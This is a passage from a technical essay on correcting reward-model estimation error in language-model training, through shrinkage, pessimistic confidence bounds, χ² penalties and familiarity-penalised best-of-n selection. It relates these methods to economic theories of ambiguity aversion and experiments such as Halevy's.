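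Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is to combine each score with a prior estimate before choosing. Suppose true rewards vary between responses with mean m and variance τ², the noise has variance s², and both are normal. Bayes' rule then gives

E[r* | score] = m + b(score − m), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

This is called shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the mean. If m is 0 and both variances are 1, then b is one half. The highest of three raw scores averages 1.20, but the response that earned it has an average true reward of 0.60. Its shrunk score also averages 0.60, so the bias is gone. In general, choosing by the shrunk score does not bias it, because the shrunk score is the expected true reward given everything the agent has seen, and the agent's choice depends only on what it has seen. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026)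 prove a version of this for online experiments in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*.

In the first example, all the true rewards were equal. An agent that knew this would set τ² to zero and value all three responses at 0, which is correct. An agent that kept τ² at 1 would still overestimate the winner by 0.42. Shrinkage removes the bias on average over the situations the prior describes, but not in each of them.

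The correction can be large in practice. *SAGE* (2026), which describes an automated search for better prompts, reports that the measured gains had an average standard error of 3.05%, while the true gains varied by an estimated 1.88% around a mean of 1.02%. At that precision, the correction reduces a prompt's measured lead over the mean to about 28% of its original size, so an observed gain of 6% shrinks to 2.4%. Mudd and colleagues compared 167 experiments at Meta with later repeats of the same experiments. Using one prior for all of them reduced the average error by 12%, while a method that shrinks extreme results less reduced it by 21%.

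### When the correction changes the choice

If all the scores are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage leaves their ranking unchanged. Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the estimate is over-optimistic, but the choice itself may still be good. The correction can justify picking A over a higher-scoring B only if B's score is less reliable than A's.

The noise in B's score is plausibly large enough to make A the better choice. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the average reward of the initial policy, and A's score is exact because all five models agree on it. B's mean score of 1.4 then shrinks below A's score of 1 if its noise variance exceeds 40% of the variance in true rewards between responses. If the five models' errors are independent, the scatter in B's scores implies a noise variance of about 1.06 for their mean. A risk-neutral agent would therefore choose A unless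 the variance in true rewards exceeded 2.65. Errors that the models share would add noise to both scores.

Unequal noise also helps explain why the true reward fell as optimisation continued in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Equal, independent noise can't produce a fall. But suppose 99% of responses are ordinary and have a noise variance of 0.25, while 1% are strange and have a noise variance of 9. True rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. A response that scores 2 is almost certainly ordinary, with an expected true reward of about 1.6, while one that scores 6 is almost certainly strange, with an expected true reward of about 0.6. So past some point, a higher score can mean a lower expected true reward.

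This still doesn't explain why one of the policies that Xu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty did far worse than its starting point. In the example, the expected true reward never falls below 0, the average for both groups. To explain that result, we also have to give the agent a lower prior mean for strange responses. That seems reasonable when the reference policy already writes decent text and most departures from it are worse, but it is a further assumption about the world.

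Unlike aversion, shrinkage raises low scores. If b is one half and the prior mean is 0, a response that scores −1.4 has an estimated reward of −0.7, so the agent prefers it to a response whose reward is reliably −1. A rule that subtracts a large enough penalty for uncertainty gives the opposite ranking. Estimation error can justify lowering the score of every uncertain response only if the prior mean is below all of those scores.

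### Lower confidence bounds

Much of the theory of learning from fixed data subtracts a margin of error instead of specifying a prior. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study an agent that has a dataset and cannot add to it. For a single choice, suppose the agent has a margin Γ(y) for each response such that, with high probability, every estimate r̂(y) is within Γ(y) of the true reward. The agent picks the response ŷ with the highest lower confidence bound, r̂(y) − Γ(y). If y* is the response that is really best, then

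r*(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − Γ(y*) ≥ r*(y*) − 2Γ(y*).

The outer steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest bound. So the agent falls short of the best response by at most 2Γ(y*), however poorly the data cover the other responses.

For an agent that takes many actions, Jin and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most twice the expected total margin along the best policy's path. They also prove that, for decision processes that are linear in known features, no method can improve on this guarantee in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

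The neutral rule, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, has no protection against estimation error. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and 100 ratings, while 99 others have a true reward of 0 and a single rating each, and every rating has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 99 single ratings is typically about 2.5, so the neutral rule almost always picks a worthless response. If the pessimistic rule subtracts three standard errors from each estimate, the good response scores about 0.7, and the rule picks it about 99% of the time. The average true reward is therefore close to 1 under the pessimistic rule and close to 0 under the neutral one. I think this is the best argument for the view, because a risk-neutral agent would choose the pessimistic rule for its average reward alone.

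A lower confidence bound overcorrects the bias. It values the winning option at about 0.7 when its true reward is 1, so the reward is usually higher than the agent estimated, whereas correct shrinkage makes the estimate match the reward on average. The bound's guarantee covers the quality of the choice rather than the accuracy of the estimate.

### Coverage and the χ² penalty

Coverage is how well the data include the responses that a good policy would choose. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it for comparisons between responses drawn from π0, with the coefficient

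C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ].

A low coefficient means good coverage. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy π0, and 1/q for a policy that always gives one particular response, where q is the probability that π0 gives that response. A suitably pessimistic agent needs only enough data to cover the policy it aims to match, whereas an agent that optimises the learned reward directly generally needs enough to cover every policy it might consider.

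One can see why this coefficient matters by bounding how far r̂ overrates a policy. Let MSE be the average squared error of r̂ on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[r̂ − r*] = E_π0[ (π/π0)(r̂ − r*) ] ≤ √( C(π) · MSE ).

It follows that, for any positive weight w,

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − w C(π) − MSE/(4w).

The last term is the same for every policy, so an agent that maximises E_π[r̂] − w C(π) also maximises a lower bound on its true reward. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence from π0 is C(π) − 1 up to a constant factor, so a χ² penalty does the same thing.

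The KL penalty is much weaker. Suppose the reward model's typical error on responses from the reference policy π0 is 0.1, and consider a response that π0 gives one time in 10,000. The reward model could be off by 10 points on this response and still have a typical error of 0.1. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty for always giving this response is only 0.92.

Huang and colleagues implement the χ² penalty as a one-line change to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's reward, β log(π/π0), with β(π/π0 + log(π/π0)), which combines the χ² and KL penalties. Suppose training leaves one response's probability unchanged, and another response has a reward one point higher. With β at 0.1, DPO would multiply the odds of the better response by about 22,000, and χPO by about 9. They prove that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well enough, and is never much worse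 than π0. They also prove that DPO plus imitation, the method of Liu and colleagues, loses such a guarantee without the convexity condition, which real language models do not satisfy. The guarantee for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, they prove that data covering only a single good policy are not enough for any algorithm.

I doubt this approach because it measures coverage response by response. C(π) is at least exp(KL(π‖π0)), so the successful policy that Xu and colleagues trained to a divergence of 114 has a coverage coefficient of at least 10^49. By this measure the data hardly cover the policy, yet it wrote good summaries. Reward models generalise across wordings, and a measure based on features of the responses could account for that. Like the KL penalty, the χ² penalty does not depend on the number of comparisons unless the developer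 adjusts its coefficient.

### Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, ask whether pessimism is really the best response to a fixed dataset. Their agent has n_i noisy observations of each of k options and picks the one with the highest

average observation + a/√n_i.

A negative *a* gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the neutral rule, and a positive *a* gives an optimistic rule that favours poorly known options. The comparison of these rules uses regret, the expected shortfall from the best option, and yields three main results.

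The first is about worst-case regret. For any a within the usual confidence margins, positive or negative, the largest regret over all problems with the given counts is at most a constant times √(log(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the smallest count and δ is a small error probability. No rule can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor, so pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are all nearly minimax optimal. They can still perform differently on a given problem, as the example with 100 responses shows. In the worst problem, the least-observed option causes high regret under every rule, so comparing worst-case regret doesn't show which rule is better.

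A finer criterion compares a rule's performance on each problem with the best that any nearly minimax-optimal rule could achieve on that problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule stays within a constant factor of that standard on every problem. Pessimism does worse than neutrality, for example, when one response has a true reward of 0 and 100 ratings, and another has a true reward of 1 and a single rating. With a margin of three standard errors, the pessimistic rule picks the better response about 5% of the time, compared with about 84% for the neutral rule.

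Their third result does favour pessimism. If one divides the regret by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. But this result depends on the weighting, which counts regret most heavily when the data are informative about the best option. Xiao and colleagues therefore call it a characterisation of pessimism. Jin and colleagues' guarantee is similarly strong only when the data cover the best policy.

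The case for lower confidence bounds therefore depends on the dataset. Xiao and colleagues also considered data that cover a random subset of the options well. Comparing upper bounds on regret, they found that the pessimistic rule beats the optimistic one with probability at least 1 − 1/k. In simulations, it was the best of the three rules on nearly all problems when there were many options. Language models are a favourable case for pessimism because there are many possible responses and the reference policy already produces some good ones.

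### Penalising unfamiliar responses in best-of-n sampling

Developers can also apply pessimism after training, during best-of-n sampling. In 2025 Huang, Block and colleagues proposed a χ²-regularised version that keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the original policy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) write that this version has strong guarantees and prevents the decline in performance at large n, but is too conservative to improve much on ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

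Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. Their uncertainty estimate works as follows.

1. Take the internal features that a frozen reward model computes for a response, at some intermediate layer.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict those features on ordinary responses sampled from the policy.
3. Use the squared prediction error as the measure of uncertainty. It should be small for familiar responses and large for unusual ones.
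4. Subtract a multiple of it from the reward score, and select the response with the highest result.

The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model by 2026 standards, with up to n = 512 samples per question. The true reward was whether the answer was correct. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard various difficult reasoning tasks. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K questions. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

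| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

These figures support the estimation view. The penalty raised average accuracy on every task, so even a developer who does not mind variation would want it. Xu and colleagues' best-of-n results also support this view, since their pessimistic reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

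It is less clear that Yu and colleagues' method works by correcting the reward estimate. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than correcting it. In the example they discuss, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format, while the familiarity score favoured a short, correct one that did. Choosing typical responses may help because they are more often right and properly formatted. The prediction error is also not a margin of error in Jin and colleagues' sense. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but made selection slightly worse, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Yu and colleagues do prove that the method improves on best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, under strong assumptions.

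### Why the sign changes when feedback is available

Yu and colleagues borrowed their uncertainty estimate from research on curiosity, where a bonus for the same kind of prediction error leads agents to explore unfamiliar situations. Jin and colleagues likewise describe their penalty as the standard exploration bonus with its sign reversed.

The bonus has a guarantee that mirrors the one for pessimism. If the agent picks the response ŷ with the highest r̂(y) + Γ(y), and the margins hold, then

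r*(y*) ≤ r̂(y*) + Γ(y*) ≤ r̂(ŷ) + Γ(ŷ) ≤ r*(ŷ) + 2Γ(ŷ).

The shortfall is now at most twice the margin of the response the agent chose. An agent that receives feedback on its choices can tolerate this because the margin shrinks each time it tries ŷ, so it soon finds out if ŷ is bad. With a fixed dataset, the margin doesn't shrink and the mistake is permanent. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that online learners inflate uncertain values to collect informative data, while offline learners deflate them because they can't collect any.

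The reversal also occurs in preference learning. For online learning, Xie and colleagues developed an optimistic counterpart to Liu and colleagues' pessimistic method. Huang and colleagues note that this counterpart reverses the sign of the imitation term. It has guarantees without the convexity condition that the pessimistic method needs.

The best adjustment for uncertainty can change from a penalty to a bonus when raters become available, even if the reward model, the response and the uncertainty stay the same. This counts against seeing pessimism as a fixed attitude and suggests that it is a tool for learning. A developer might use both adjustments in one project, first giving a bonus to responses that could turn out to be excellent so that raters see them, then penalising whatever uncertainty remains when choosing the policy to release. The reversal doesn't rule out aversion, though,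 because information is useful to anyone who can act on it. A risk-averse investor will also pay for a trial that might reveal a good investment.

### The prior and the width of the margin

How well shrinkage works depends on the prior. In the example with 100 responses, suppose the agent's prior has a mean of 0. If the prior variance is 0.5, the agent shrinks the lucky rating of 2.5 to 0.83 and correctly picks the well-tested response. If the variance is 1, it shrinks the rating only to 1.25 and picks a worthless response. Mudd and colleagues found that shrinkage with a single normal prior could do worse than no correction when the true effects were heavy-tailed. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that the best correction for selection depends on how far apart the options are.

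Meta could estimate its prior from many past experiments and check the results against repeated experiments. A reward model's developer can seldom do either, because training never reveals r*. The developer can measure the total variance of the scores, τ² + s², but not how much of it comes from real differences and how much from noise. Disagreement in an ensemble helps only with errors that the models do not share. If several reasonable priors recommend different responses, estimation theory provides no way to choose among them, and guarding against the worst of them means using the maxmin rule.

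Lower confidence bounds do not require the prior, but they are also worst cases. Subtracting Γ(y) applies the maxmin rule to an ambiguity set with a separate interval for each response. Xiao and colleagues themselves mention that maximising a lower bound is consistent with Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. A defender of the estimation view can answer that these intervals come from data and narrow as data accumulate, as ambiguity sets built from preference data also can. But data alone do not determine whether the margin should be one standard error or three.

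The estimation view suggests using whatever margin gives the highest average true reward. In one of Yu and colleagues' GSM8K tests, accuracy at 512 samples rose from 71.2% to 81.0% as the weight on familiarity went from 0 to 0.8, and fell to 79.8% when familiarity was the only criterion. Estimation error can justify a weight of about 0.8 in that test. A developer who wanted more caution than that, even with lower accuracy, would need some form of aversion to justify the choice.

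## Whether choices can reveal which aversion an agent has

Suppose an agent gives response A even though response B has a higher mean score. The agent may dislike ambiguity, dislike risk, or believe that B's score is too high. Economists face the same problem with people. They cannot inspect a person's reasons, so they ask whether the competing explanations ever predict different choices. For an agent with a learned reward, the answer depends on whether its choices involve one source of uncertainty or two.

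### One value with two readings

An agent with variational preferences values an option f at

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) },

where p ranges over all probability distributions over the possible states of the world and c(p) is a charge whose lowest value is zero. One can picture an adversary who picks the distribution that hurts the agent most but has to pay for it. The maxmin rule belongs to this family, with an all-or-nothing charge.

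In 2001 the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a softer penalty, c(p) = θ KL(p‖q), where q is the agent's best guess at the true distribution and a larger θ means more trust in q. Preferences with this penalty are called multiplier preferences. With a reward ensemble, the states are the reward models, q gives each model its weight, and model i's score r_i replaces u(f).

The multiplier value always equals the entropic value, and the proof is short.

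1. Let Z = E_q[exp(−r/θ)], and define new weights p*_i = q_i exp(−r_i/θ)/Z, which favour the models with low scores.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r_i = −θ log(p*_i/q_i) − θ log Z.
3. Substituting this into E_p[r] + θ KL(p‖q) cancels the terms in q and leaves θ KL(p‖p*) − θ log Z.
4. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. The minimum is therefore −θ log Z, which is the entropic value.

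Five equally weighted models score response B at 3, 3, 3, 0 and −2, and θ is 1. The adversary raises the fifth model's weight from 20% to 87%, which lowers B's expected score from 1.4 to −1.68. The penalty for changing the weights adds back 1.14, so an agent that doubts the weights values B at −0.54. An agent that trusts the equal weights but dislikes spread in the scores, with the utility function −exp(−r), also finds B as good as a certain score of −0.54. The two agents agree in this way about every response the five models can score.

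### Where the two families overlap

A second family of preferences starts from a single trusted distribution. Second-order expected utility values an option at

V(f) = E_q[φ(u(f))].

For each state, the agent works out the option's expected utility, using any odds it knows. It then applies an increasing function φ to each result and averages over states. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes variation between states more than variation from known odds.

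Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proved that multiplier preferences are exactly the overlap between variational preferences and second-order expected utility. Under variational preferences, adding a constant k to utility in every state adds k to every option's value, so the ranking doesn't change. Second-order expected utility has this property only if, for every k, φ(x + k) equals a positive multiple of φ(x) plus a constant. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this, and aversion to uncertainty narrows the exponential ones to −exp(−x/θ). So no φ reproduces the agent's choices if the adversary's penalty is a statistical distance other than KL divergence, and no penalty reproduces them if φ is neither linear nor of this exponential form.

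By the same theorem, the multiplier agents within the variational family are those that obey Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, when two options pay the same in some event, the amount they pay there does not affect their ranking. People break it with Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, because their preference between two bets reverses when yellow becomes a winning colour in both. A multiplier agent that treats the three colours as its states cannot make those choices.

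An agent can make Ellsberg's choices because it is more averse to one source of uncertainty than to another. Machina and Siniscalchi show this with a version of Ellsberg's urn based on work by Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul. The balls and prizes are the same as in the original, but the balls are numbered from 1 to 90 and the first 30 are red. The number drawn has known odds, while the colouring of the other 60 balls is unknown. A bet on red depends only on the number, but a bet on black also depends on the colouring, so an agent that is more averse to uncertainty about the colouring prefers red.

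When all the uncertainty is of one kind, a multiplier agent chooses exactly as an expected-utility agent with a more concave utility function would, so, as Strzalecki notes, no observer could tell them apart from such choices alone. In the example of two reward models that disagree about brief answers (C) and thorough answers (D), either ambiguity aversion or risk aversion could lead an agent to rank the compromise E, which scores 0.4 under both models, above C and D. No risk-neutral agent with a single belief ranks E above both, but a risk-averse agent with even weights and θ at 1 does, because it values C and D at 0.38 each.

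Even the rule of taking the lowest score, the harshest in common use, is hard to identify from an agent's choices. The entropic value of K equally weighted scores is within θ log K of the lowest one. With five equally weighted models and θ below 0.06, an agent using the entropic value therefore ranks two responses just as the minimum does if their lowest scores differ by at least 0.1. Choices could distinguish the two rules only when the lowest scores are closer than that.

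Some reward models give each response a single distribution of possible scores. For these models, Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic rule by positing an adversary, then identify the rule as a standard measure of risk. Both descriptions are correct. The rule converts each response's distribution into one number, whichever description is used, so no set of choices could be evidence for one over the other.

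### A test with two sources

An informative test needs two responses with the same overall odds but different sources of uncertainty. Response R adds a joke to a plain answer. Half of users enjoy the joke, which is worth 1, and half do not, which is worth 0. Every reward model predicts this even split. Response U bluntly corrects a mistake in the user's question. Either everyone values the correction and it is certainly worth 1, or nobody does and it is certainly worth 0. Half the models predict the first outcome and half the second.

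If the models have equal weights, both responses have a 50% chance of earning 1. The values below assume that all the models share a scale.

| Rule | R | U |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropic value of the pooled spread, θ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Minimum of the pooled spread | 0 | 0 |
| Entropic value across models only, θ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Maxmin rule across models | 0.50 | 0 |
| Entropic value within models only, θ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

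An agent that looks only at the pooled spread must value R and U equally, however cautious it is, but one that averages within each model before applying caution across models prefers R. This is the two-urn problem again, with R as the urn whose mix is known. Strzalecki analyzes the urns in the same way and shows that a multiplier agent prefers the known urn for every finite θ.

A preference for R over U could also come from a belief that the pessimistic models are more likely to be right, or from shrinking U's uncertain score towards a low prior mean. Adding a response that plays the role of Ellsberg's other colour can rule out both explanations. Let U′ be a response that is worth 1 exactly when U is worth 0, such as quietly going along with the mistake. As with the two colours in Urn I, any single belief gives U or U′ at least an even chance of earning 1. An agent that cares only about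 its overall odds therefore likes U or U′ at least as much as R. If an agent prefers R to both, it must care about something besides its overall odds, whatever its belief and however risk-averse it is.

It does not rule out an agent that uses lower confidence bounds, subtracting a margin from U and from U′ because both estimates are uncertain. A developer may have adopted that rule only to raise the average true reward. Choices can show that an agent treats unknown odds differently from known ones, but not whether the developer built it that way because of a dislike of ambiguity or because of estimation theory.

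A taste for hedging is weaker evidence than the comparison between R and U. An agent that values every option by the average of its worst half of outcomes likes to hedge between C and D. But if it treats known odds the same way, both R and U are worth 0 to it. Dean and Ortoleva prove more generally, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, that once an agent departs from expected utility when the odds are known, a preference for hedging no longer guarantees Ellsberg's pattern. An agent that distorts known odds more than unknown ones can show the opposite pattern.

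The same comparison can measure how strong the aversion is. The tester replaces R's even chance with a known chance m and lowers m until the agent is indifferent between R and U. For an agent that averages within models and applies the entropic value across them,

m = −θ log( (1 + exp(−1/θ)) / 2 ),

which is 0.38 at θ = 1 and approaches 0.5 as θ grows. A maxmin agent that allows any weighting of the models has an m of 0.

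Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring ambiguity attitude*, used this method on survey data from more than 5,000 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Each person chose repeatedly between an urn with an unknown mix and an urn with a known mix that changed between questions. A winning bet paid 15 euros or dollars. The median matching chance was 40.6% among the Dutch and 47.0% among the Americans. If winning is worth 1, these chances correspond to θ of about 1.3 and 4.2. About 23% of the Dutch and 36% of the Americans preferred the unknown odds. The method needs no information about how people value money, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

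### What reward models record

Whether a trained agent can respond differently to R and U depends on what its reward model records. An ordinary reward model outputs one number. If raters split evenly over R, each member of an ensemble learns a score of about 0.5, which doesn't show that the raters disagreed. The spread of the ensemble then reflects only disagreement between models. An agent that uses the lowest score in the ensemble values R at 0.5 and U at 0, as the maxmin rule does. It distinguishes the two sources of uncertainty only because its reward model discards the division among raters, and it would ignore that division even where it mattered.

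The planner that Brown and colleagues built behaves similarly, because it averages within each reward function before it takes the worst part of the distribution. With all its weight on the worst half, it values R at 0.5 and U at 0. Its choices follow Ellsberg's pattern, although Brown and colleagues describe the method in terms of risk.

A single network that outputs a distribution can have the reverse problem. Hahami and colleagues mention a method by Nicolai Dorka that learns a distribution of rewards by quantile regression and trains the policy on its lower quantiles. If raters disagree about R in the training data, such a network may give R a wide distribution. With only one network, the width of U's distribution depends on how that network generalises. Training on the lower quantiles could then penalise R but not U.

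Hahami and colleagues treat ensembles, Bayesian final layers, and quantile models alike, as sources of one distribution per response. If a developer includes disagreement both between annotators and between models in that distribution, Hahami and colleagues' rule gives R and U the same value.

Keeping the two apart takes an ensemble whose members each predict how raters' verdicts will vary. The total variance of a response's reward then splits into two parts:

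total variance = average variance within models + variance of the models' means.

The variance of 0.25 lies entirely within the models for R and entirely between them for U. Further ratings would soon show which models are right about U, but the split over R would remain. Asking several people about the same pair of responses also helps, because one verdict per pair cannot show directly whether raters disagree.

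### Separating belief from attitude

The matching chance m reflects both how much an agent dislikes ambiguity and how much ambiguity it believes there is. Baillon and colleagues point out that their single parameter cannot separate the two. The same problem arises with a maxmin agent. If it values U at 0.38, its ambiguity set includes weights on the favourable models as low as 38%, but the agent may have included them because it thinks they are plausible or because it wants to be careful.

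Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model in 2005 that gives belief and attitude separate places. In the language of reward models, their smooth ambiguity model values a response at

Σ w_i φ( E_i[r] ),

where w_i is the agent's belief that model i is right and E_i[r] is the response's average reward under that model. The weights describe what the agent believes, and the curvature of φ describes its attitude. A concave φ means that the agent dislikes variation in average reward from one model to another. If φ is linear, the agent is neutral towards ambiguity and uses the mean. If φ is exponential and θ approaches zero, the agent approaches the maxmin rule over every model to which it gives any weight.

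Machina and Siniscalchi illustrate the model with the urn of 90 balls. Suppose the agent thinks the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability. Winning is worth 1, and φ is the square root. A bet on red has a known one-third chance of winning, so it is worth √(1/3), or 0.58. A bet on black has either a two-thirds chance of winning or no chance, so it is worth ½√(2/3), or 0.41. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 0.82, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 0.79. The model reproduces both typical choices without evaluating bets by their worst case.

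Separating the weights from φ is useful when the reward is learned. New comparisons can change the weights while φ stays fixed, so the agent becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, without manual changes to a penalty. Developers can also debate how much the agent should dislike ambiguity without revisiting which reward models are plausible.

The two parts are harder to recover from behaviour. An agent with an exponential φ and θ at 1 values U at 0.38 if it believes U's chance of earning 1 is either 100% or 0%. An agent with θ at 0.63 gives U the same value if it believes the chance is either 90% or 10%. The second agent sees less ambiguity but dislikes it more. Klibanoff and his co-authors identify the two parts by also using bets on which probability distribution is the true one, though they concede that such bets may not always be observable. Machina and Siniscalchi add that ordinary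 choices do not in general reveal the two parts separately, although later work found conditions under which they do when the same experiment repeats indefinitely.

An experimenter can settle a bet on an urn's composition by opening the urn, but nobody can inspect r* to settle a bet on it. The developer of an explicit ensemble can read the weights in the program and only has to infer φ from choices. A policy network trained on pessimistic scores contains no such list of weights, and the developer can't simply read off its beliefs or its attitude.

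Machina and Siniscalchi question what the model measures even when an experimenter can open the urn. In that setting, an agent with a concave φ is simply more risk-averse about what is in the urn than about which ball comes out. On this reading, preferring R to U shows that the agent treats the two sources of uncertainty differently, but not that it lacks a trusted probability.

### Two penalties in place of one

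An agent may also be cautious about both sources at once. It can use one parameter, θ_in, for the spread within each reward model and another, θ_out, for the spread across models. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, asks when such an agent is really using a single penalty. Its value for a response takes two steps:

v_i = −θ_in log E_i[exp(−r/θ_in)], and then V = −θ_out log Σ w_i exp(−v_i/θ_out).

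If both parameters equal θ, then exp(−v_i/θ) equals E_i[exp(−r/θ)]. The second step averages these over the models, which gives the entropic value of the pooled distribution. When θ is 1, the agent values R and U at 0.38 each. Disagreement between models now affects its choices only through the overall odds. Hashidate proves that equality is also necessary for the two penalties to reduce to a single KL penalty on the joint distribution of models and outcomes. With θ_in fixed, only the exponential function produces this reduction. Strzalecki's theorem singles out the same function with a different argument.

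When the parameters differ, the caution an observer infers varies from one response to the next. Let e be the share of a response's total variance that comes from disagreement between the models' means. For small stakes, the agent behaves as if it had a single parameter θ′ given by

1/θ′ = (1 − e)/θ_in + e/θ_out.

R has an e of 0 and reveals θ_in, while U has an e of 1 and reveals θ_out. Hashidate assumes that every model gives every outcome a positive probability, so U is strictly a limiting case, but the formula is accurate near it. For example, suppose half the models give a response a 90% chance of earning 1 and the other half give it a 10% chance, so that e is 0.64. An agent that is neutral within models and has a θ_out of 1 values this response at 0.422, and the formula gives 0.421.

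Two responses with different values of e are therefore enough to identify both parameters, provided the observer knows which models the agent has in mind. The responses need to differ substantially. In Hashidate's example, an investor with θ_in at 1 and θ_out at 3 considers a claim that pays in a boom, about which two forecasts differ. Only a tenth of the claim's variance comes from that difference, and the investor's apparent parameter is 1.06, barely different from 1.

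A developer might tune one pessimism parameter to handle both disagreement among raters and disagreement among reward models. If raters disagree on most of the tuning prompts, the parameter will mainly reflect how much caution is right when raters disagree. The policy will then apply the same caution to unfamiliar prompts on which the reward models disagree, although the tuning never tested it there.

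### Known odds in two stages

Another response, L, helps to interpret a preference for R. Like U, L is worth either 1 to everyone or 0 to everyone, but the agent knows that a fair coin decided which half of the models is right about it. Economists call this a compound lottery, and an agent reduces it by multiplying the probabilities through and considering only the final odds. An agent that dislikes only unknown odds values L the same as R, while one that dislikes spread across models, whatever its origin, values L the same as U.

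In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) ran essentially this comparison on people. Participants bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns, which held ten balls each.

- Urn 1 held five red and five black balls, which corresponds to R.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mix, which corresponds to U without trusted weights.
- In urn 3, a ticket drawn from eleven set the number of red balls anywhere from 0 to 10.
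- Urn 4 held ten red or ten black balls with equal probability, which corresponds to L.

Participants stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The computer then drew a random offer and bought the bet if the offer was higher, which gave them a reason to state their true price. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 participants and 20 dollars for another 38.

The leading theories make different predictions about the three urns with known odds. The table gives values with a win worth 1. The smooth agent has θ = 1 and also applies its caution to known two-stage odds. The last row shows Uzi Segal's model, in which the agent distorts probabilities at each stage, here by squaring them.

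| Agent | Urn 1 | Urn 3 | Urn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, with expected utility for known odds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smooth, θ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Segal's recursive model | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Halevy counted people as neutral to ambiguity if they gave urns 1 and 2 the same price, and as reducing compound lotteries if they gave urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price. Of the 23 people who reduced compound lotteries, 22 were neutral to ambiguity, and 113 of the 114 people who were not neutral did not reduce them. The people who did not reduce compound lotteries fell into two groups of similar size, one close to the smooth pattern and one close to Segal's. Almost nobody behaved like the maxmin agent in the table, which cares about unknown odds but treats all three known urns alike. Halevy concluded that a theory of how people respond to ambiguity should also explain their dislike of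 compound lotteries.

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a weaker link. They offered a 50-euro prize to 115 students, 75 of them advanced engineering students at an elite French school, and added a third compound lottery that resembled the way they had filled the ambiguous urn.

| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
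|---|---|---|
| Reduced, neutral to ambiguity | 22 | 13 |
| Reduced, not neutral | 1 | 4 |
| Did not reduce, neutral | 6 | 17 |
| Did not reduce, not neutral | 113 | 81 |

More than half of the ambiguity-neutral students failed to reduce compound lotteries, and 4 of the 17 who did reduce them, all engineers, were still averse to ambiguity. Abdellaoui and colleagues also report that in a later study by Halevy, 20% to 30% of participants remained non-neutral to ambiguity after being taught to reduce compound lotteries. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found that attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely associated with attitudes to two-stage uncertainty when the second layer was subjective than when its odds were objective. When the compound odds were simple enough, most participants reduced them correctly.

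Both experiments in the table classify people by whether their stated values are exactly equal. Someone who states values a little carelessly will look averse or attracted to ambiguity and will also seem unable to reduce compound lotteries, which could account for part of the association between the two. The engineers and the trained participants are more relevant to software, which multiplies probabilities without mistakes. Their results suggest that ambiguity aversion can persist even when people calculate probabilities correctly, though this evidence includes only four engineers.

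The dispute matters partly because it bears on whether ambiguity aversion is rational. In the theories of Segal and of Kyoungwon Seo, an agent that reduces compound lotteries must be neutral to ambiguity. If failing to reduce them is a mistake, then on those theories ambiguity aversion is a mistake too, and developers would have no reason to copy it. In the smooth model, an agent may reduce compound lotteries, treating L like R, and still value U less.

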